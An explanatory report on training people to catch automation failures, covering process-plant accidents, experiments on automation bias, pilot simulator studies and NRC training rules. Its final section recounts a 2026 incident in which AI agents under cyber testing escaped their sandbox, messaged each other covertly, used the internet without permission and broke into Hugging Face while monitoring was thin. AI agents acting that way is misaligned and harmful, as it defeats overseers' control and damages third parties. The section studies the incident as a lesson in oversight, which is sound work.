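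A short hydrogen-safety case from h2tools (2025) shows that operators may also fail to use their authority after training. The operator had learned that he could stop the work, but he did not. Repeating the policy to such an operator is unlikely to be enough. He also needs to practise stopping work and to see managers accept a stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

A written limit helps with both problems because operators know what to look for and no one has to defend a private judgement against colleagues who want to continue. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended detailed stop-work procedures and regular training in using them, especially during alarm floods. It also called stop-work authority a "last resort", because it depends on someone speaking up against a group during an upset.

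### Why better protection comes before better training

A safety function that automatically closed the naphtha feed when the absorber tower was too full could have kept liquid out of the fuel gas, without operators having to diagnose the overflow amid the alarms. Designers had considered an automatic closure of this kind, and a project note called it "good design", but they dropped it in 2016 because they judged the tower's relief valves sufficient. The relief valves protected the tower from excess pressure but did not stop liquid leaving through the gas pipes. The furnaces' own automatic protection could act only after liquid was already in the fuel gas system.

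That left operators responding to alarms as the main defence against the overflow. Training could have improved their chances, but they would have had to apply it during an alarm flood, with a new board operator and about half an hour between opening the valve and the overflow. BP also had good reason to prefer automatic protection. In 2005 an overfilled tower at its Texas City refinery led to an explosion that killed 15 workers, and BP's own guidance on overfilling listed automatic shut-off among the acceptable protections.

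The Board's first recommendation was therefore for engineered controls that prevent overfilling without relying solely on people. The Board also asked the American Petroleum Institute, which publishes industry standards, for guidance on fuel gas drums and on preventing overflow in pressure vessels generally, including operator training.

The refinery has since limited how far the naphtha valve can open, which cuts its maximum flow from an estimated 30,000 barrels a day to about 10,000. It has also installed an automatic drain to the flare system and an alarm that sounds when the drum's two level sensors disagree by more than 10%. These changes address the route the naphtha took, but the overhead drum can still fill when Crude 1 is unstable, and closing or restricting the valve to the gas plant leaves more naphtha in it, so operators still have to know when to stop the tower. They can also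 bypass the new automatic drain, so their training has to cover that too.

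## Experiments on training people with automation failures

After each of these accidents, investigators could establish what was missing from the operators' training, but could only estimate whether that training would have changed the outcome. An experiment can train many people in different ways, put them all through the same failure, and count how many intervene. The results so far favour giving people practice with failures, although people seem to learn mainly about the kind they practised.

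Researchers study two related habits. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the system's output without enough checking, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator overlooks a problem because the automation did not report it, for example by letting a tank overflow because no alarm sounded. In a commission error, the operator follows incorrect automated advice, for example by shutting a healthy valve because a diagnostic computer wrongly identified it as faulty.

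### A simulated life-support system

Much of the evidence comes from a computer task called AutoCAMS, in which a participant supervises the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. Automatic controls keep the oxygen, pressure and other conditions within target ranges until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and, in most versions, lists what to do. The participant orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right.

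The task lets researchers see how much participants check. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings stay hidden until the participant clicks on them and disappear again after ten seconds, so the computer can log everything each person opens. Participants also have two side jobs, recording one reading every minute and clicking on a symbol that appears at unpredictable times. The side jobs make the test more realistic. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

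### Practising missed alarms

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers excluded for not following the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. In a second session they learned to use a diagnostic aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it.

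For half of the students, the aid then worked perfectly on all ten practice faults. For the others, it gave no alert for two of the ten, and an experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit about any faults they had overlooked. The experiment therefore compared a warning alone with a warning plus practice with feedback.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Among the students who had only heard the warning, 80% (8 of 10) failed to notice this fault before a reading reached an extreme level, compared with 18% (2 of 11) of those who had practised missed alarms. The groups were small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

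The students who had practised also looked at more readings while the aid was reporting no fault, about 19 a minute compared with 14. The data only partly support the idea that practice helped them catch the failure by making them watch more closely, because students who caught the first missed alarm had not checked measurably more than those who overlooked it. Practice may also have taught them what an unreported fault looks like on the graphs, which would help even if they checked no more often than before.

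The aid missed another fault later in the test, the thirteenth. This time 22% of the students who had only been warned overlooked it, almost the same share as in the other group. They had apparently learned from a single missed alarm on the job what the others learned during practice. People can evidently learn this quickly, but in a real plant even the first missed alarm may lead to an overflowing tank.

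Practice with missed alarms did not make the students more sceptical of the aid's diagnoses. During the first nine faults, both groups checked about 60% of the readings needed to confirm those diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the two groups did about equally badly.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because by then both groups had met missed alarms during the test. With 23 people, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate difference. The high error rate is still informative, because most of the students had just noticed the aid miss a fault, and most of them believed its output on the next one anyway.

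### Practising wrong diagnoses

An earlier experiment with 24 participants, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the opposite pattern. Some trainees saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during practice, while the rest were only told that it might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at more readings while the aid reported no fault.

Better checking should lead to fewer commission errors, but that experiment was too small to show whether it did. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. That is about five people across two groups, too few to learn much about either group.

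A later experiment used a larger sample and tested participants a week after training. Its 45 participants each trained for three and a half hours on a similar process-control task, with an aid that was fully reliable, sometimes missed faults, or detected faults but sometimes misdiagnosed them. In the three-hour test, all of them met both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. The Berlin students were also willing to accept a wrong diagnosis after seeing missed alarms.

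Automation bias also caused many more errors when the aid misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. In another process-control experiment, people first grew used to an aid that was always right. Some then lost the aid without warning, while others received wrong advice from it. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid did, probably because an operator without an aid has to work out the fault from the readings, while an operator given a wrong diagnosis has to find grounds to reject it. A course that covers only missed trips and silent alarms would therefore leave out wrong diagnoses, which are harder to handle.

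The best evidence that experience can reduce commission errors comes from the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 88 engineering students. After training, half the students received a wrong diagnosis for the first fault of their working session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. For the other half, that final wrong diagnosis was the first they had seen. All the students expected a longer session, so they could not guess when it would end.

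| Correct diagnoses before the final mistake | No earlier mistake: followed the wrong diagnosis | Earlier mistake: followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early mistake was thus associated with about three-quarters fewer commission errors. This result is fragile because it rests on only eleven errors, split nine to two. If the split had been eight to three, the difference would not have been significant under the same statistical test. The early mistake also came at the start of the work rather than during training, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of what a training course could achieve, although an instructor could easily arrange a similar first session.

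The researchers had expected people to become more careless after a longer run of correct advice. In the table, however, fewer people followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, a difference small enough to be chance. The 20 correct diagnoses took only about two hours, so the result is weak evidence about operators whose equipment has been right for five years.

### Trust and checking

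Trust ratings alone may not show how failure training affects people's checking of an automated system. Manzey and colleagues collected these ratings and also logged what people checked. Trust fell sharply after the aid's early mistake and recovered slowly as it gave correct advice, but checking stayed high throughout. In the groups that worked for the full two hours, students who had experienced the early mistake opened 97% of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for those who had not.

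In the experiment with the one-week gap, different training also led to different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test. Researchers who relied on a trust questionnaire could therefore conclude that the training had worn off when it still affected behaviour. They could also overestimate the training's effect on behaviour, because people can say they distrust a system and still accept its next recommendation.

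The difference between 97% and 92% seems too small to explain a drop in errors from nine to two. This may be partly because opening a reading is a poor measure of whether someone has used it.

### Looking at a reading without taking it in

Manzey and colleagues first noticed this in an experiment with 56 students. Eighteen followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Seven of these had skipped some of the necessary checks, but the other eleven had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid.

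In the logs, students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed something did not fit. Students who looked at contradictory readings and still accepted the diagnosis spent no longer than usual, which suggests they had not noticed the contradiction.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Of the eleven who accepted it, six had not completed their checks. The other five had opened everything, but four could not correctly report the readings. Three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, when the actual flow was much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he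 could not give a clear reason.

Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, 73 could recall all the readings they had checked. The memory test therefore separated the two groups well, but people who have just discovered a contradiction have a particular reason to remember it.

Logs and forms may therefore not show employers whether training has worked, because an operator can open the right screens and tick every box without comparing the readings with the aid's diagnosis. Instructors can test for this by stopping an exercise and asking what a reading was and whether it fitted the diagnosis. They could also require trainees to write down the expected value before opening the display. These practices address the failure more directly than an instruction to check more often, but neither Manzey and colleagues nor the other experimenters tested whether such practices would prevent errors.

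The earlier experiment, with 56 students, found a drawback of highly automated aids that failure training also has to address. One of the three aids it compared gave only a diagnosis, a second also recommended actions, and a third carried out the actions once the participant had confirmed the plan. The more automated aids helped more while they worked. When the students had to return to manual control, however, those who had used the third aid, unlike the others, had not improved at stabilising the system. They remained good at diagnosing faults, which they had kept practising.

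Someone who rejects an automated diagnosis still has to do the automation's job. A course that teaches people only to spot failures may therefore leave them in the position of the Ethiopian 302 crew, who correctly switched off an automated system but could not do its work with the hand wheel.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches much more pessimistic conclusions than these experiments. It says that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and that complacency also occurs in experts and cannot be overcome with simple practice.

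The conflict is partly about wording. Preventing errors is a higher standard than reducing them, and none of the training described here prevented them completely. Two of the students who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked the first one in the test, and two of those who had met an early wrong diagnosis still followed the last one. "Simple practice" is also different from practice with failures. Someone who practises for another hundred hours with a reliable system mostly learns again that the system is right.

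This evidence supports the review's view of instructions. All the students in the missed-alarm experiment heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it, yet most of those who received only that warning overlooked the first failure. Reading a bulletin about a failure is more like hearing the warning than doing the practice, which is a reason to doubt employers who send out new safety instructions electronically and count their staff as trained.

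The review also covers experts and teams, whereas the favourable training results come mainly from engineering students working alone. The students have a similar education to future control-room operators, but differ in experience and in what they stand to lose by stopping a process unnecessarily. On present evidence, employers can expect failure practice to reduce the kinds of error it covers, but should still design systems assuming that some trained operators will make those errors.

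Trainers also have to choose which failures operators practise, because nobody can practise them all. Bahner and colleagues recommend covering each automated function and the ways it could fail. Training with the diagnostic aid in their experiment would therefore include at least a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis. A plant with dozens of safety functions would need many more exercises, and trainers will need the hazard analysis to decide which come first.

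### Familiar drills and unfamiliar emergencies

The students did not know when the aid would fail, whereas pilots in routine training often know exactly what is about to go wrong and may practise the response without having to recognise the problem.

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how well emergency training carries over to unfamiliar situations. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes their experiment with eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All eighteen responded correctly when an emergency appeared as it had in training, but pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways.

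The pilots therefore knew the responses but could not always tell when to use them. Geven argued that people have to learn to recognise an emergency. Boeing's tests for the 737 MAX were also weak on this point, because they showed pilots a moving stabiliser without the other warnings that would accompany it.

Casner advised varying the drills: "Change it up and sometimes take them by surprise." His experiment gives a good reason to try this but does not show that it works, because the researchers varied how the emergencies appeared, and all of the pilots had come through ordinary airline training. Testing the advice requires giving two groups different training and then the same surprise emergency.

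### Varied practice in a flight simulator

In 2018, Dutch researchers published the results of a training experiment with twenty airline pilots. The pilots practised responding to engine or rudder failures in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a model largely unfamiliar to them.

If one engine loses power, the other turns the aircraft to one side and makes it roll. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings, but these have less effect as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, they could not keep this aircraft level with the good engine at high power. A pilot who felt the aircraft starting to roll might instinctively add power, which would make the roll worse. It was safer to keep the speed up or reduce power on the good engine.

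Both groups practised for about half an hour, on fourteen short flights with the same types of failure. Pilots in the predictable group heard beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated each type several times in a row. Pilots in the varied group heard only that something would go wrong, and they received an explanation after the first flight of each pair. For this group, the researchers also changed the order and timing of the failures, the side affected and the weather.

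For the test, the pilots had to take off from a different airport and fly a circuit. The right engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Both groups had practised these failures separately, but neither had practised landing with them.

| Measure | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average power on the good engine as speed fell to 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
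| Share of the final stage flown with helpful uneven power | 18% | 46% |
| How well they understood the problem, by their own rating out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in flight. Three in that group added power when the ailerons stopped working, which made matters worse.

During the test, the varied group responded better once they had named the failures, but they were not significantly faster at naming them. Geven stresses recognition, whereas this result suggests that varied practice can also teach the principle behind a response. Here the principle was how speed and uneven power affect control, and someone who understands it can work out a landing that nobody has demonstrated.

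The varied group had taken longer to identify failures during practice. An instructor comparing the two methods by practice performance would probably have preferred the predictable one, even though it led to far worse landings about an hour later. Examination results at Three Mile Island had been falsely reassuring in a similar way.

Both groups also faced a surprise unrelated to their practice, an airspeed indicator that slowly drifted below the true speed. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the fault and the predictable group took 136, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. Both groups found the fault about equally startling. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that varied practice makes people better at handling surprises in general. Practising many kinds of engine failure would not necessarily prepare a pilot for an automatic function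 they had never been told about.

The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only ten pilots, mostly from one airline, and the researchers moved three pilots between groups to balance experience. Three pilots in the varied group had also lost aileron control during practice, which was the main danger in the test. The difference in successful landings remained significant without those three.

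### Trials in which everyone was trained

People who check an AI model's output face a problem much like that of the students with the diagnostic aid. The advice is usually good, and checking it takes effort. In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who had been trained to use AI received either correct or deliberately wrong advice from a language model.

Hospitals need to know how much wrong advice lowers trained physicians' diagnostic accuracy, and a trial of this kind can measure that. It cannot show how much the training helps, because it has no untrained physicians for comparison. Suppose that trained physicians diagnose 80% of cases correctly with good advice and 70% with bad advice. The trial would produce these results whether or not the training helped. If untrained physicians would fall from 80% to 50%, the training prevented two-thirds of the drop, but if they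 would also fall from 80% to 70%, it prevented none.

Measuring the benefit takes four groups, with and without training and with correct and wrong advice. If T stands for the accuracy of trained people and U for that of untrained people, the protection that training provides is

(U with correct advice − U with wrong advice) − (T with correct advice − T with wrong advice).

In the first version of the example, this is (80 − 50) − (80 − 70) = 20 percentage points. This formula isn't enough to judge a course, because training could also reduce the harm from wrong advice by teaching people to ignore the aid. Someone who ignores it might score 65% whatever it recommends. Wrong advice would then do no harm, but the person would score 15 points lower whenever the advice was correct. A useful course has to reduce the harm from wrong advice while keeping most of the benefit of correct advice.

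The process control experiments leave a similar question open. Both groups in the missed-alarm experiment heard the warning, so the results show what practice adds to it. They don't measure the effect of the warning alone, so they are of little use to an employer choosing between a short briefing and no training.

### How long the effect lasts

Most of these experiments tested people within hours of the failure used to train them. The Dutch pilots took the surprise test in the same simulator session as their practice. The longest gap was one week, in the experiment with 45 participants. By comparison, US process-safety rules allow up to three years between refresher courses, and an operator may encounter no real failure in that time.

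The students who met one wrong diagnosis kept checking even as their trust recovered, which suggests a habit that could last. But they kept it up for two hours, in a session where they had just seen the aid fail, and months of correct advice could still weaken the habit. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects normally develop over months and years, and that it is hard to tell how compressing them into a few hours affects their strength.

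The necessary trial would require more than a longer wait, because a surprise test also trains the people who take it. In the missed-alarm experiment, the students who had only heard a warning did about as well as the others after their first missed alarm. Testing the same people after three, six and twelve months would therefore retrain them each time, so researchers would need separate groups for each interval. With 44 people in each group, as in the combined comparison of early mistakes, testing trained and untrained people at three intervals would take 264 participants. At an error rate of 20% or less, even that might be too few to show a gradual decline.

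## Finding training gaps before an accident

Without running a trial with 264 people, an employer can look for gaps in its operators' knowledge by listing what they need to know about each safety function, then checking that list against its courses and against what operators say and do when tested. The law has required American nuclear power stations to do much of this since 1993, using a method called the systems approach to training. Other industries can use most of this method, but they need to take care when applying it to equipment that acts without an operator.

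### How the nuclear rule came about

In 1982 Congress ordered the NRC to regulate the training of nuclear plant workers, after inquiries into the Three Mile Island accident found their training inadequate. Lochbaum's *Nuclear Worker Training* (2016), written for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, recounts that the industry preferred to regulate itself. The commissioners voted three to two for a policy statement instead of a rule. According to an NRC history, the statement endorsed accreditation by the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that a policy statement did not satisfy the law. The NRC issued its rule, 10 CFR 50.120, in April 1993, fourteen years after the accident.

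The rule covers nine categories of plant staff, and the rules on operators' licences contain similar requirements. Every plant must derive its training from a systems approach, which 10 CFR 55.4 defines by five elements. A parallel rule for uranium enrichment plants, in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.76.95 Training*, lists them as well:

1. a systematic analysis of the jobs people will do;
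2. learning objectives, derived from that analysis, describing what people should be able to do after training;
3. training designed and delivered to meet those objectives;
4. tests of whether trainees have mastered them;
5. evaluation and revision of the training in light of how trained people perform at work.

The NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a July 2026 draft guide for its reviewers, uses the example of a failed controller that normally keeps the water level steady in a steam generator. The job analysis lists the task with one verb and one object, as "respond to level controller failures". Staff then decide whether the task needs training, usually by rating its difficulty, its importance and how often operators perform it.

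The next step is task analysis, which identifies the task's starting conditions, its critical steps, the standard to meet (such as a time limit), the knowledge each step requires and the points where an operator may have to take another path. Trainees learn which signals feed the controller before they study how it responds to a false signal or run it by hand in a simulator. Each trainee then has to show individually that they can do the task.

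A lesson has to match its objective. If the objective is for trainees to be able to analyse a fault, the NRC does not accept a lesson that explains only what the system is for.

### Tasks missing from the list

Because the method starts from what operators do, it can miss equipment that works without them. The NRC acknowledges that a safety system that needs no manual action produces no operator task in the traditional sense, although operators must still check that it works. The NRC suggests adding tasks such as "Monitor the operation of the … system".

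This is an improvement, but it fits poorly with the NRC's own criteria, which require a task to have a definite beginning and end and an observable result. A better entry for the tank in the first section would be "confirm, within half a minute of the level reaching 90%, that the inflow has stopped", which an instructor can mark as done or not done.

Experts find it hard to notice what a task list leaves out, so the NRC advises starting with too much detail and cutting later. It also advises against reusing task lists from earlier reactor designs, saying they would add irrelevant tasks. Old lists can also lack the tasks that new equipment creates.

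A training gap can also appear when a plant stops teaching a task. Lochbaum describes an owner that did this for certain refuelling jobs. Years later, untrained workers failed to refit the head of a reactor vessel properly and misunderstood both methods of checking it. The NRC's draft guide calls for periodic review of the whole task list, including tasks not selected for training, which could help a plant catch such a mistake.

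### Simulators

Before 1979, many plant owners sent operators to a simulator run by the reactor's manufacturer, where time was limited. According to Lochbaum, by 2016 every plant had ready access to a full-scale replica control room, and operators spent every sixth week retraining in classrooms or simulators.

More hours help only if the simulator can reproduce the failure. In April 2026 the NRC proposed to endorse ANSI/ANS-3.5, a 2018 industry standard for simulators, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* (2026). Under the NRC's draft training guide, the instructions for each exercise should list both the symptoms trainees have to recognise and the correct response. An instructor who writes down "level rises while pressure falls" will find out by running the exercise whether the simulator can show it.

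### What inspections have found

Between 2018 and 2022, NRC inspectors recorded 1,912 findings at operating reactors and linked 35 of them, or 1.8%, to training. All 35 were of very low safety significance. The NRC's *Report on the Effectiveness of Training at Operating Power Reactors* (2023) gives these counts, but some of its yearly percentages are wrong. The NRC concluded that training programmes continued to meet its requirements.

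The numbers are reassuring about everyday competence but weak evidence of how operators would handle rare failures. An operator who would not recognise a missed trip may make no mistakes until one happens, so inspectors would have nothing to record before then. Lochbaum also cites a pass rate of 85 to 89% in the NRC's written examinations as a sign that they are reasonably challenging. They may be, but the pass rate does not show whether the questions cover the right failures.

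Much of the checking also falls to the industry. The NRC accepts INPO accreditation as a means of complying with the rule, and every operating plant had it when the NRC reported in 2023. NRC staff attended 19 of the accrediting board's 20 meetings in the year to May 2023, but in 2022 they observed only one accreditation team's visit to a plant. The NRC's *Annual Report On Training* for 2005 says that the agency checked compliance with the systems approach "for cause", meaning after a sign of trouble. When inspectors do come, they sensibly start by watching people work, which is the first objective in the NRC's current procedure, *Training and Qualification Effectiveness* (2026).

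The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) listed the regulations on operators' licences among those due for revision. In September 2026 the agency proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight that would apply to existing plants, as gHale reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). The new Part 53 rules for commercial reactors still use the systems approach, as eCFR's *Training and qualification of commercial nuclear personnel* shows.

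### A gap table for one safety function

NRC reviewers can carry out a "vertical slice" review, in which they choose one task and follow it through the job analysis, objectives, lesson, test and later revisions. This can expose gaps that reviewers would miss if they checked only that the documents exist. In an NRC example, a plant has a properly documented job analysis, but someone has wrongly marked a necessary task as needing no training.

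A gap table applies the same idea to one safety function, and also records what an operator says when asked and does in a drill. The invented example below uses the tank from the first section, which fills at 2% a minute and has a trip that should close the inlet valve at 90%. "Yes" means the document covers the point.

| What the operator must know | Hazard study | Procedure | Training material | Operator's answer | Drill result |
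|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trip closes the inlet valve at 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| With the trip in bypass, close the inlet by hand at 85% | Yes | Yes | Missing | Correct | Correct |
| How to check that the inlet valve has closed | Yes | Yes | Yes | "The 'closed' light comes on" | Correct, with a dead logic solver |
| Above 91% with liquid still flowing in, press the emergency stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct | Noticed at 97% |
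| If the button does nothing, close the hand valve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct | Ended at the button |
| A three-minute response must start by 94% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct | Correct, at 2% a minute |
| How to recognise a frozen level reading | Missing | Missing | Missing | Not asked | Not run |

Only the first row is sound. The other six each contain a gap that a different method brings to light.

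Someone can also compare the hazard study with the syllabus. For each operator action the study relies on, they record the page of the course that teaches it, or leave a blank if no page does. This reveals the missing bypass lesson. Questions and drills didn't reveal the gap because this operator had learned the rule from a colleague, but the next recruit may not have a colleague who teaches it.

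The comparison works only if the hazard study identifies which safety function protects against which hazard. In *Safety Instrumented System Functional Safety Assessment Experiences*, Keswick (2019), a consultant who assesses plants against IEC 61511, describes studies too poorly recorded to show this and recommends labelling each protection with its equipment tag. He also found missing or incomplete operator training, and risk calculations based on wrong assumptions about how effective operators would be. He gives no counts, so it is unclear how common these problems are.

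Whoever makes the comparison also needs the full hazard study. Airlines could not have used it to discover that their 737 MAX courses omitted MCAS, because their manuals omitted it too. Boeing could have, because its hazard assessment covered an unwanted MCAS activation.

In a task analysis, an analyst walks to the hand valve with an operator and goes through every step of closing it. They find that the wheel will not turn without a wrench, which is in a locked store. Every document includes the instruction to close the valve, and the operator had repeated it correctly, but nobody had tried to follow it. The instructor had ended the drill as soon as the operator pressed the emergency stop. The analyst should also time each step, because fetching the wrench may take longer than the tank takes to overflow.

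**Alarm review** is called rationalisation in ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. A team goes through the alarms one at a time and records what could cause each one, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how much time there is to do it. Any blank in this record can reveal a gap. At Toledo, the team would have found no procedure for responding to the fuel gas drum's high-level alarm.

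For the tank, the team asks the process engineers for the current filling rate and learns that a new feed pump has raised it to 3% a minute. The level now rises 9% during a three-minute response, so the operator has to begin by 91%. The shut-off valve still takes half a minute to close, during which the level can rise from 90% to 91.5%. An operator who waits to be sure that the trip has failed will therefore respond about ten seconds too late.

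All five columns of the table showed 94% because they all used the old rate. Better training can't solve this problem, but lowering the trip point to 87% would let the operator confirm a failure at 88.5%, with 50 seconds left before the response had to start. Keswick found a similar weakness in real projects, where teams had assumed a safety function was fast enough without fully working out the time available.

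Asking operators to talk through a failure can reveal mistakes that a drill misses. The NRC allows its inspectors to ask people technical questions about their jobs. A useful question gives the operator a reading, such as a tank level of 92% and rising, and asks what has happened, what he would do, and how he would know it had worked. In this example, the operator says he would look for the "closed" light, which shows only that the logic solver has sent the command to close the valve. The drill did not reveal his mistake because it simulated a dead logic solver, which sent no command, so the light correctly stayed off. With a stuck valve, the light would have come on while the tank kept filling.

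The interviewer needs the wiring diagram, or at least someone who has read it, because a supervisor may share the operator's belief about what the light means. Interviewing operators from different shifts separately also helps, because if they all give the same wrong answer, the course or the display is probably at fault.

Of these methods, only an **unannounced drill** directly tests whether an operator notices that a rule applies. The operator in the example could explain exactly when to press the emergency stop, but in a simulator session with several other alarms sounding, he noticed the missed trip only at 97%, a minute and a half before the overflow.

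The instructor should write down what counts as a pass before the drill begins. Keswick notes that an equipment test with no pass criteria has little or no value as evidence, and the same is true of a drill. Without criteria, it is tempting to pass an operator who eventually responded correctly. Where there is no simulator, instructors can feed a false reading to a practice display, but they should not let a real tank approach its limit. Someone else must watch the running plant during the drill.

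**Review of near misses.** Suppose the level display froze for twenty minutes last winter, and an operator noticed only because he happened to compare it with the flow meter. Maintenance staff replaced the sensor and closed the report. A training reviewer would ask how he had recognised the fault, and whether the other operators would have. The reviewer would use the answer to write the last row of the table, which nobody could have written from the hazard study. Reviewing earlier incidents in the same way could have exposed the training gaps at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

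The NRC's draft guide lists lessons from operating experience among the reasons to revisit the analysis of training needs. When someone has performed badly, the guide's first step is to determine whether the cause was a lack of knowledge or skill, or something else such as faulty equipment or a bad procedure. In the tank example, hanging the wrench beside the valve would be a better fix than a course about the locked store.

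### What these checks can miss

All of these methods depend on someone having already imagined or encountered the hazard. Near-miss reviews add only events that happened and that someone noticed and reported. A surprise drill can test only a failure that an instructor thought to include. A table with every box filled in may therefore still omit a hazard, and the people who compiled it would find the omission hard to spot.

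Records can also give false confidence. A signed attendance sheet proves only that someone attended. An examination is better evidence, but the NRC accepts a pass mark of 80%, and an examination covering many lessons may test only some of their objectives. If two of 50 questions cover missed trips, a candidate could get both wrong and still score 96%. An employer that relies on operators to catch missed trips should mark those questions separately and require correct answers.

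A drill announced in advance mainly tests recall, and recall was not enough for many of the airline pilots in Casner's experiment. Once one crew has done a surprise drill, the others may hear about it, so instructors need several versions. Similarly, the NRC asks that computer-selected questions for written exams come from a bank large enough to keep the exams from becoming predictable.

A plant with 40 safety functions and seven rows for each would have 1,400 boxes to fill, many of them requiring an interview or a drill, so it makes sense to start where the hazard study relies on an operator's action and a mistake would do the most harm. The table also goes out of date, as the new feed pump showed. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires periodic assessments of whether a plant is still operating as its designers assumed, and these would be a natural time to repeat the exercise. Keswick has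 found that these assessments are less common than those for new projects, especially at plants whose safety systems predate the standard and have not changed much.

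## OpenAI, May to July 2026: responders who saw the warnings and let the tests continue

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had already seen warning signs in late May, when they noticed an agent exchanging messages it should not have been able to send, and agents using the internet where OpenAI had not allowed it. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert to similar behaviour and advised that the test could continue. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who misread what was happening in their reactor, OpenAI's responders correctly identified much of what the agents were doing, but they did not see it as a reason to stop the test.

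OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026, along with a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The two documents give the dates of the main decisions but not the responders' reasons for them.

### A test with fewer protections than usual

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands and use software tools over many steps. Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how well the model can find and exploit security flaws. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. The agents work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what the agents can reach. OpenAI turns off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, because the filters would hide what a model can do.

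In a chemical plant this would count as a bypass. A bypass is reasonable if something else provides the missing protection, which here was mainly the sandbox. OpenAI had software that reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and flags signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. If agents escaped the sandbox, staff would have to learn of it from general security monitoring or by chance. A plant that follows IEC 61511 must give its operators procedures for a bypass, but OpenAI has not published what it told its responders about running tests this way.

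At OpenAI, researchers ran the tests, on-call responders investigated security alerts, and some leaders were responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Nobody had a job quite like a refinery board operator's, watching one console for a whole shift. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers conducting the test. Information could therefore easily fail to pass from one group to another.

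### What staff saw and decided

The times below are in UTC.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent exchanging messages, and agents using the internet without permission | OpenAI does not say; the activity continued |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test | Advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
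| 5 July | The failure of an internal software service, and signs that somebody had taken control of it | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Resumed the cyber tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Nothing, while the agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, of a break-in | Asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
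| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 about unusual activity by accounts linked to the same internal service | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence connecting OpenAI's agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face and blocked all new ExploitGym runs |

The agents had been leaving each other messages on the internal service that supplied their software packages. The first message dates from 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file for its task asked whether another agent had it. On 26 May agents used the same service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed unauthorised access around that time. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI knew in May that its models were exploiting a flaw. OpenAI's report shows only that a team noticed the access, not that the team understood how the agents had obtained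 it.

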